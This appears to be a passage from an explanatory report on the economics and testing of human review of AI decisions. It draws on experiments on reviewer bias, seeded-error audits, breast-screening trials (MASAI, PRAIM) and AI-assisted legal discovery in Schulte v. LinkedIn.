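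How much errors cluster therefore matters as much as how many there are. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look for mistakes. A company choosing between two systems with the same overall error rate should take the one whose mistakes are easier to predict.

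Selective review still leaves the errors the AI made with confidence, 20 of the 50 in the example. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the American food aid programme. When reviewers saw only the cases AI had flagged and corrected 60 percent of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions reached the target. When they corrected all of those errors, 21 did. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases made a bigger difference, raising the number to 24 at the lower correction rate and 27 at the higher one. The simulation doesn't show how real caseworkers would perform, but it suggests that improving reviewers' accuracy on flagged cases can't make up for leaving the other cases unreviewed.

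### What the formula leaves out

A rare but very expensive error can greatly raise the average loss per error, *L*. With the improved AI and a 20 percent catch rate, reviewing every invoice would break even if *L* were about €3,000 instead of €500. One error in a thousand that cost €2.5 million would raise the average that far. At 50 errors a month, the company would see such an error about once every twenty months, so a six-month test would probably not include one, and the company would conclude that review costs more than it saves.

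The company should therefore set apart the cases where a mistake could be ruinous. The simplest way is to use the possible loss on each invoice instead of the average. For invoices outside the least confident 5 percent, a review pays for itself only if an error would cost more than about €7,100, so the company could review those above a certain size and leave the rest. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) similarly adds up the actual value of the fraud that automation lets through and blocks, and counts audits of automated decisions as part of the human workload.

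If the company could not survive the loss, even a well-calculated average is the wrong basis for the decision. Lonkar proposes limits on errors in critical items, such as amounts and account numbers, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset those errors. A system that too often read €1,250 as €12,500 would fail, however well it transcribed the supplier's address. The proposal is theoretical, but it suits losses that nobody can reverse.

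People also learn from reviews how the AI fails, but the formula doesn't count this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an organisation may sensibly leave decisions to people who predict worse than the AI, if it needs the information they gather while deciding. The company can pay for this learning separately, through random audits. A hundred careful audits a month at €10 each would cost €1,000. If a new invoice format caused errors in one invoice in a hundred, the errors would cost €50,000 a month, and the audits would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one in the first month.

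Human review can also keep people able to do the work without the AI, but this can require far more human work than learning about errors does. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as learning from cases where the AI fails and losing skill otherwise, so a more reliable AI leaves them with less practice. In this model, radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI to keep their skill. That figure depends on assumed rates of learning and forgetting, and the problem disappears if checking a correct output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. An organisation that wants people to be able to take over should fund practice directly rather than use the need for it to justify reviewing everything.

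The error rate is only an estimate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how many cases a worker must audit before it is safe to stop checking. If the break-even error rate is 0.85 percent, 352 cases without an error are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the AI's rate is no higher. The invoice company's break-even rate is 1.5 percent, so it would need about 200. But even if the AI's true error rate is 0.5 percent, a random sample of 200 has only a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. If the sample contained one, the company would need about 320 cases in total to reach the same conclusion. To be safe, the company should use the top of the plausible range for *p* in the formula instead of its best guess.

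Caution is sensible because trusting the AI too much usually loses more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's main example, a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, including the time others spend on the errors that get through. A worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only 7 minutes. Both figures assume that the worker still does some checking. Lijo also ran an experiment with AI reviewers. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs when given an error rate ten times too low, and in none when given the true rate. People may react less sharply to a number in their instructions.

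Lijo also points out that the person who pays for a missed error is often not the person who skipped the check. Suppose that wrongly refusing a loan costs the lender €50 in lost profit and the applicant €2,000, because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. With the other figures as in the first invoice example, a review loses €2.58 if the lender counts only its own loss, but gains €13.42 if it also counts hers. The lender should calculate both figures. If reviews are worthwhile only when applicants' losses are counted, removing the reviewers saves the lender money at the applicants' expense, and whoever approves the change should know that.

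The lender should leave legal duties out of the calculation. If it counted the expected fine as a cost, an unlawful design would score higher than a lawful one whenever the fine was smaller than the saving. It should exclude every unlawful design and then use the formula to compare the rest. Where the law requires a person to take part in every refusal, *V* may be negative for all the remaining designs. The lender should then choose the one with the smallest loss, provided the review is still meaningful.

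### Whether the sums turn rights into costs

Someone refused a benefit may have a right to have a person consider her case, even if the refusal was correct. The formula gives no value to the hearing itself, so a review that confirms a correct refusal is worth exactly −*c*. An official who relies on this calculation may start to see her right as an expense to reduce.

The usual reply is that the calculations only compare designs the law already allows. In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best design both with automation allowed and with it ruled out, because they recognised that society may prefer people to make the final decision. In their experiment, requiring a person to decide every statement lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A legislature might want to know that figure, but it doesn't show that the requirement is a mistake, since people may value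 a human decision for reasons other than accuracy.

This only partly answers the objection, because the law often requires meaningful review without saying how long it should take. A benefits office could lower *c* by giving reviewers two minutes per refusal instead of ten, and if they seldom caught errors anyway, the change would look better under the formula. The office should therefore decide what a fair hearing requires before it uses the formula. Where the law requires no human review, the reply gives no reason to think that the cheapest design treats people fairly. The office then has to decide for itself whether it owes them a hearing, and it can't settle that by raising *L*.

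## Testing whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the reviewer's catch rate and false correction rate, and ordinary management records include neither. An organisation can't safely rely on figures from published experiments, because the results vary too much. In one experiment on hiring and lending, professionals followed the AI's strongest advice only 55 percent of the time. In another, on hiring, people went along with a biased AI up to 90 percent of the time. The experiments are more useful for learning why reviewers miss errors, and therefore what an organisation's own test has to measure.

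### Fair advice and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether professionals would filter out discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). To get applicants whose real performance they knew, the researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. These participants then played a game in which each received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

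The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and a score from a short questionnaire that stood in for an interview. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their own pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw grades from the fair AI and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told the AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

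The professionals followed the generic and fair AIs equally often, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow the fair one more. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the widest gap possible, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Afterwards, users of the generic AI and users of the fair AI rated their systems as equally fair.

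The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone were about four percentage points more likely to pick a woman than an otherwise similar man. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, both Italians and women became less likely to be chosen. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The detailed analysis in the longer report finds that reversal among male professionals, but a weaker effect among female professionals.

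The professionals also gained nothing from the advice, as their average results show.

| | Decided alone | Had the fair AI | Had the generic AI | If they had always followed the fair AI | If they had always followed the generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| HR professionals: sums solved by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |

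Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That seems right, since people sided with the AI only 55 percent of the time. Their reasons for overriding it had little to do with whether it was fair or accurate. The last two columns probably exaggerate what they lost, because the models were trained on the same applicants they scored. The task was also artificial. Bankers can draw on their training when they read a real loan file, but that training is of little help in guessing how a stranger will behave in a game.

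*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger deference. Its 528 participants had four minutes at a time to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers simulated an AI that favoured white or non-white men, either as often as real language models had (moderate bias) or every time (severe bias). Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group it did up to 90 percent of the time. According to the trade publication HR Dive, participants matched moderate bias and followed severe bias only slightly less. Hiring experience made no difference. When participants took a test of unconscious associations before the task, they chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job 13 percent more often.

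The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wilson and colleagues deliberately made the résumés about equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, whether or not it followed the AI's suggestion. The bias existed only in the pattern across cases, and each participant saw just two biased sets of recommendations. Someone who checks cases one at a time can seldom see this kind of discrimination, however careful they are. An organisation worried about it has to compare outcomes between groups, even if it also tests individual reviewers.

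### Checking scores and text

A reviewer has a chance of catching an error in an individual output. In the teaching-video study by Dong and colleagues, twelve experts objected to 44 percent of the planted errors in a language model's scores and to 10 percent of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, with 29 percent caught when the score was two points off and 55 percent when it was four points off.

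The experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they had spotted a problem with the AI's rating. That does no harm if the expert's own rating was right. But in an office, an objection helps only if it changes the decision the office issues, so a test should count corrected decisions and ignore doubts that reviewers noted but didn't act on.

People miss many errors even in documents that no AI has touched, so a catch rate of 44 percent doesn't prove that the AI has made reviewers less careful. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which researchers planted major errors in scientific manuscripts and sent them to human peer reviewers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten errors, and 68 percent of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine.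 Short training courses helped only modestly. Measuring how the AI's answer affects a reviewer therefore requires knowing how the same reviewer performs without it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Some of the misses happen because the targets are rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), people who looked for tools in simulated baggage missed 7 percent of them when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when one bag in a hundred did. Caruso and colleagues later pooled studies of this effect.

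The AI's answer can also act as an anchor. A reviewer who sees "approve" before opening the file tends to look for reasons to approve and stop after finding one. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues isolates this effect fairly well, because participants treated comparable candidates equally until the recommendations appeared. The grade also affected the choice in the JRC experiment, even after the researchers controlled for everything else on the screen, though the effect was much smaller.

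*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the earlier evidence, much of it from aviation and process control, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Complacency, meaning failure to monitor the machine, appeared mainly when other tasks competed for attention. Reviewers who have to clear a queue while answering the phone work under similar conditions.

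There is less direct evidence on how time pressure affects office review. Recruiters at a Danish job portal produced more balanced lists of candidates at each stage where they looked more closely, but people also look more closely at candidates they already like. The portal tells recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods. The researchers think this may explain why the balance varied from month to month, but they did not test it.

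Reviewers can put in less effort even when they have enough time. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality one. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Not looking also explained all of an AI model's misses when Lijo had it check financial figures. The model fixed the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. People are less consistent, but an organisation can record whether a reviewer opened the supporting document. This separates errors that nobody looked for from errors that a reviewer saw and accepted.

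Loss of skill happens more slowly. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced an AI that points out growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards.

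This large drop over a few months fits Bainbridge's old worry about operators who no longer practise. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. It also measured unaided work. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths alone may still be good at judging the ones the AI points out, but would be less likely to notice those it overlooks.

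### Where reviewers do correct the AI

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months and 58,765 vacancies. For each vacancy, an AI recommends 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can look through the list or ignore it. The recruiter then searches the database by hand and contacts about 23 people on average. Names, photographs and gender are hidden.

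The study's main measure is the share of women in the database whom the recruiter contacts, divided by the same share for men. A value of 1 means the recruiter contacts women and men at the same rate, and a value below 1 means the recruiter contacts women at a lower rate.

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiter searching by hand, AI's list ignored | 0.813 |
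| Recruiter using the AI's list and then searching by hand | 0.854 |
| – of these, candidates taken from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, candidates found by hand afterwards | 0.876 |

The combination did best, but the comparison with recruiters who worked alone is weak. Recruiters chose when to open the list, partly based on the job's apparent difficulty and its industry, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start. A comparison within the vacancies where recruiters opened the list is more convincing. The list's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters picked from it had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters corrected part of the AI's imbalance, and the choice of vacancies can't explain that.

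It is less clear that the recruiters corrected errors. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, so nobody can say whether the more balanced lists were also better. The ratio compares all the women and men in the database regardless of occupation, so some of the remaining gap may reflect which jobs were open. One of the two researchers also works for Jobindex. Even so, seeing the AI's list first plainly didn't pull these recruiters towards its imbalance, contrary to a simple account of anchoring.

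These recruiters differed from the people in the hiring experiments in several ways. They viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and could look for better candidates, whereas participants in an experiment could only accept or reject what was on the screen. The people they contacted could reply that the job did or didn't suit them, so the portal had some evidence of how well its recruiters were doing. The 13 professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after the JRC experiment complained that they lacked this kind of feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the JRC unit that ran the study, accordingly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

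Feedback alone may not teach reviewers to catch the AI's errors. A researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The same article mentions child welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's bad advice. Such experts often know things about a family that aren't in any database, and this may matter more than practice.

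The broadest evidence supports that reading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier for its fake hotel reviews, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to improve results where people alone were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make results worse where the AI was better. So a reviewer is most likely to help on cases where they would do better than the AI unaided, and an organisation can find out which cases those are.

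### Whether ineffective review is worse than none

Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies don't protect the public from bad decisions. He also argues that they do harm by making flawed systems acceptable. An agency criticized for its algorithm can answer that an official makes the final decision, instead of defending the algorithm itself, and can blame the official if the decision turns out badly.

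Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification and evidence and approve or reject them.

Others accept that oversight often fails but would keep the requirement and add tests to it. The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, called for the law to require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. It argued that nobody should deploy a system in its existing form if reviewers couldn't prevent its biases. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of human control, and warns that without such assessment oversight could leave people worse off. The EDPS defines oversight as effective only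 if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. These positions are close to Green's, though they rely more on assessors than on public approval. A reviewer who passes this year may fail once the AI makes fewer errors, so continuous testing can also catch failures that evidence gathered before adoption would miss.

Oversight sometimes works, which also counts against Green's argument. If Jobindex had removed its recruiters and contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's list, women would have fared worse. The reply that a hearing is valuable for its own sake is weaker, because that value doesn't justify an algorithm that produces bad refusals.

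Green's argument is strongest against rules that require only that a person be present, because those rules attach no consequences to ineffective review. For example, Polish advisers had the authority to override an algorithm but no time to use it. Testing reviewers weakens the argument only if a bad result has consequences. An agency could even use testing to deflect criticism, by announcing that its reviewers "passed" when they had caught only 40 percent of the errors.

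### How to run the test

To measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes in the AI's proposed decisions, the travel insurer from the earlier example would need to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real claims.

The best source of errors for the test is the AI's own past mistakes, such as those the insurer found when people decided a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's answers. Mistakes invented for the test may be too obvious. The test should include small errors as well as large ones, because the experts in the study by Dong and colleagues caught nearly twice as many of the large errors as the small ones.

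The test should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Together they found 93, and the other seven were all pieces of information he had deleted. People probably struggle with omissions too, since nothing on the page shows that something is missing. For the insurer, an example might be a summary of a medical claim that doesn't mention that the patient was already ill before the trip.

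The seeded claims should arrive in the normal queue and look like any other claim. Someone outside the team keeps the list of them and makes sure no customer receives a wrong decision because of the test. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when, even if knowing makes them somewhat more careful.

How often the insurer plants errors matters because of the effect that Wolfe and colleagues found. If real errors turn up in one claim in fifty and the insurer plants errors in one in five, it will measure reviewers who are far more alert than usual. Planting one error per hundred claims changes their experience much less. At that rate, 60 planted errors require 6,000 claims, which takes two months if the team reviews 3,000 a month.

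The insurer should also have reviewers decide some claims before they see the AI's answer. It can choose these at random from claims of the same kind and difficulty as the seeded ones. Suppose reviewers get 42 of 60 such claims right without seeing the AI's answer, but only 24 of 60 right when they see a wrong answer from the AI. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 13 to 47. The AI's answer is then misleading them, and the insurer could hide it until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision. If reviewers also got only 24 right without seeing the answer, hiding it would not help, and they would need better information or training.

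These tests assume that someone knows the right answer, which is not always true. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that an AI agent and a human auditor agreed on 86 percent of the 340 statistical claims they checked. A third check settled the disagreements and found that both had made errors. For insurance claims that involve judgement, the insurer should have two experienced people decide separately and a third resolve their differences. It should leave out of the test any claim on which reasonable people still disagree.

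Next comes the arithmetic. If reviewers corrected 24 of the 60 seeded errors, the catch rate is 40 percent, but another 60 errors would have given a somewhat different figure. A simple way to calculate the range is to add two catches and two misses, which corrects for the small sample. That gives 26 of 64, or 40.6 percent. The margin either side is

1.96 × √(0.406 × 0.594 / 64) = 0.120

so the 95 percent interval runs from about 29 to 53 percent.

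A range this wide can matter. In the first invoice example, where the AI got 2 percent of invoices wrong, the value formula gives a break-even catch rate of about 30 percent. A clerk who caught 24 of 60 errors would probably be worth the cost, but the interval extends slightly below 30 percent, so he might not be. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 370 errors. Most organisations would do better to accept the uncertainty, repeat the test every few months and combine the results, so long as neither the AI nor the work has changed much.

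The interval is also too narrow if the errors are not independent. If six reviewers each see the same ten errors and two of those are very hard to catch, the team may record twelve misses that all come from those two errors. Giving reviewers different errors reduces this problem. Results for a single reviewer are even less precise. Someone who catches four errors out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 17 to 69 percent, which is too wide a range for ranking reviewers.

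The insurer measures the false correction rate in the same exercise. It takes a random sample of claims that the AI decided correctly and counts how many the reviewers changed. Litvak's benchmark leaves out this rate, so a reviewer who objected to every decision would get a perfect score.

Finally, the insurer should check that the seeded errors resemble real ones. It can have experts reassess a random sample of the claims that reviewers approved. Suppose reviewers corrected 30 real errors in a month, and the sample suggests that they missed about 70 more. Their catch rate on real errors would then be about 30 percent. If the seeded test had given 60 percent, the seeded errors were too easy. The estimate for real errors is even less precise than the seeded one, because errors are scarce among approved claims and the figure of 70 might rest on only a handful found in the sample.

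### Why the overruling rate is not enough

Many organisations already record how often reviewers overrule the AI, and it is tempting to use that number in place of a test. A low rate seems to show either that the AI is excellent or that the reviewers are asleep, depending on who is arguing. It can't show either without more information, because the overruling rate mixes three unknown quantities:

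overruling rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *p* is the AI's error rate, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false correction rate, as before.

Two offices can overrule the AI equally often and still leave very different numbers of wrong decisions. Suppose each office reviews 1,000 claims and overrules the AI on 10, a rate of 1 percent. In the first office, the AI got 10 claims wrong. The reviewers corrected nine of them and reversed one correct decision, so two wrong decisions remain. In the second, the AI got 100 claims wrong. The reviewers corrected six of them and reversed four correct decisions, so 98 wrong decisions remain.

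A high rejection rate is no more reassuring than a low one. The professionals in the JRC experiment rejected even the AI's strongest advice about 45 percent of the time, and chose no better than people who had no AI. Asking reviewers whether they rely on the AI doesn't help much either. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants who said they did were no more likely to follow its advice than those who said they didn't.

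Changes in the overruling rate can still be a useful warning. If it falls from 4 percent to 1 percent over a summer, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have begun to approve claims without reading them. Testing the reviewers with new seeded errors and measuring the AI's error rate again on a blind sample will show which happened.

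## Cutting back review in stages: breast screening and legal document review

A test with seeded errors measures how much reviewers catch now, but it can't show what happens when there are fewer reviewers. In breast screening and legal document review, people have reduced human checking and developed ways to measure what gets missed.

### Why two radiologists read each scan

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). If they suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

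Even when two radiologists read the same mammogram, they miss some cancers. Doctors diagnose some of these before the next screening and call them interval cancers. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. In earlier studies, 20 to 30 percent of them had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. A rise in interval cancers would therefore be a sign that a programme had cut human review too far.

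### The Swedish trial

MASAI was a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden, who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. The radiologists could see the score. After a first look at the scan, they could also see the AI's marks around suspicious areas if the score was 8 or more. The AI never cleared or recalled a woman on its own.

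The researchers made use of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. About one in 14 scans that scored 10 showed cancer, compared with one in 1,000 of the rest. They expected that radiologists who knew the score would miss fewer cancers in scans that scored 10 and raise fewer false alarms in the rest.

They also decided in advance that they could halt the trial if AI-supported screening found only three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about five in the normal programme. After 80,000 women, AI-supported screening had found 6.1 per 1,000 and double reading 5.1, so the trial continued. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the full screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports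 the results for interval cancers.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not purely good, and the trial's main measure was interval cancers instead. The rates in the table amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, but it makes a large increase unlikely.

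In the MASAI trial, the AI chose which scans got a second reading and also helped the remaining reader, and the results don't separate the effects of the two. The help may have let the remaining reader find cancers that a second reader would otherwise have caught. MASAI therefore did not test what happens when an organisation removes half its reviewers and gives the others no new help.

The radiologists also prevented many false alarms. The AI flagged the riskiest 1 percent or so of scans, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 the AI had flagged, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 recalls to the AI group's total of 861.

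### The German study

A larger study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Every scan still had two human readers. The AI tagged as normal the 57 percent of scans it rated least suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5 percent clear, a "safety net" feature showed a warning and prompted them to look again.

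With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The safety net led to 204 of the cancers found. But this evidence is weaker than MASAI's, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. Some used it for the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and a series of checks gave similar results. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

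In PRAIM, the AI also scored the comparison group's scans without showing anyone the results, which is the study's most useful feature for other organisations. It tagged 107,164 of those scans as normal, and radiologists found 25 cancers among them. If the AI had cleared those scans without human review, it would have missed about 2 percent of the 1,202 cancers found in that group.

In the group that used AI, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans the AI had tagged as normal. That is 1.3 per 10,000, compared with 2.3 when neither radiologist could see the tag. Chance or the radiologists' choice of scans could explain the difference, but so could automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans with no tag. An organisation that wants to measure what its AI misses should therefore use reviewers who can't see the AI's answer.

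### From one reader to none

At least one radiologist still read every woman's scan in MASAI. The obvious scans to stop having radiologists read would be those the AI scored lowest. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, which works out to about 100 hours of reading for each cancer found.

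Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the AI tagged as normal. The workload would have fallen by 57 percent, and the AI group would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than the comparison group. In the study itself, every woman had a human reader. In a Spanish trial called AITIC, the AI did clear low-risk scans. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, this reduced the workload by 63.6 percent. ScreenPoint makes Transpara, an AI system for reading mammograms. The workload figure also does not measure how many cancers the AI missed.

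Hospitals and regions have so far mostly replaced the second reader with AI and kept the first. In a Stockholm study of 55,581 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers, while one radiologist plus AI found 261. Healthcare in Europe reports that the hospital then replaced one reader with AI. The Capital Region of Denmark first simulated the change on past scans from 114,421 women, according to a talk by its head of screening (Vejborg (2026), *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*). ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* mentions further randomised trials under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

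All these programmes have to deal with software updates. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the Transpara version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of screening-detected cancers, up from 87.1 percent, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45 percent. That update looks like an improvement, but a programme has to check before it can know. MASAI's main result came out three years after the last woman joined, and by then the tested version was no longer the newest.

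### How lawyers check documents they haven't read

In American civil lawsuits, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, a process called discovery (disclosure in England). Lawyers used to read every document that might matter, which became very expensive once a large company could hold millions of emails. With technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. Software learns from these labels and scores the rest, and the lawyers set the low-scoring documents aside unread.

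Recall and elusion show whether this worked. Recall here means the share of all relevant documents that the process found, not calling patients back. Elusion is the share of set-aside documents that are relevant. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the set-aside documents.

Suppose a company has 500,000 documents. The software sets 400,000 aside, and lawyers find 36,000 relevant documents among the other 100,000. They then read 1,500 of the set-aside documents at random and find 15 relevant ones, so elusion is 1 percent. That suggests about 4,000 relevant documents in the whole pile, and recall is

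36,000 / (36,000 + 4,000) = 90 percent

Because of the sample's size, the true recall could be anywhere from about 85 to 94 percent.

Elusion can be low even when recall is poor. If the lawyers had found only 1,000 relevant documents, the same 1 percent elusion would mean the process had missed 4,000 out of 5,000, a recall of 20 percent. Reporting only the error rate among cases an AI settles alone can mislead in the same way. A fraud team might find that only 1 percent of the claims its AI cleared were fraudulent, even though that 1 percent accounted for most of the fraud.

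### How US courts accepted it

In 2012, Judge Andrew Peck approved computer-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) calls his opinion the first to do so and quotes his assurance that lawyers no longer need to fear being the "guinea pig".

*Schulte v. LinkedIn* extended this approach to generative AI. LinkedIn Premium subscribers are suing the company in the Northern District of California, alleging that it monopolised a market. In May 2026, LinkedIn disclosed that it would use Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, to filter out irrelevant documents (DLA Piper, 2026). LinkedIn would first narrow the collection with search terms. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the tool would make the final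 relevance decisions.

The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from applying search terms before the AI review and to make the company disclose measurements of the tool's performance. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in an order signed on 30 June 2026. She treated the tool as a form of TAR. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) explains that courts dislike "discovery on discovery" (demands for information about how the other side searched) and allow it only when someone has identified a specific defect. Speculation that the process might be inadequate was not enough, and according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), neither was the number of documents involved.

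The order makes no finding on the tool's accuracy. It also doesn't bind other judges, though Whittaker, in *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, thinks its reasoning may appeal to lawyers in England and Wales. LinkedIn kept human checking. HaystackID's *"Search, Forward" with AI* describes a process in which lawyers check samples from each category the tool assigns instead of reviewing every document.

The plaintiffs may struggle to identify a specific defect without the measurements that would reveal it. They might still find one through other evidence, such as an email in the production that mentions a report LinkedIn never handed over. But a missing document that nothing else mentions would probably stay hidden. It is safer to agree on disclosure before the review starts. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, where the two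 sides had negotiated a protocol specifically for generative AI review.

### A procedure for other organisations

An organisation that wants to reduce its own review can borrow methods from both fields. It should first run the AI silently, while people decide every case as before, without seeing its answers. The travel insurer from the earlier examples could do this for two or three months.

When the AI flags a claim that a reviewer approved, a silent run doesn't show which was right. The Stockholm researchers dealt with this by sending scans that the AI flagged to a meeting of radiologists, even if both readers had passed them. The insurer can have a senior reviewer decide all the disagreements. That person should also decide a random sample of the claims where the AI and the reviewer agreed, since both may be wrong.

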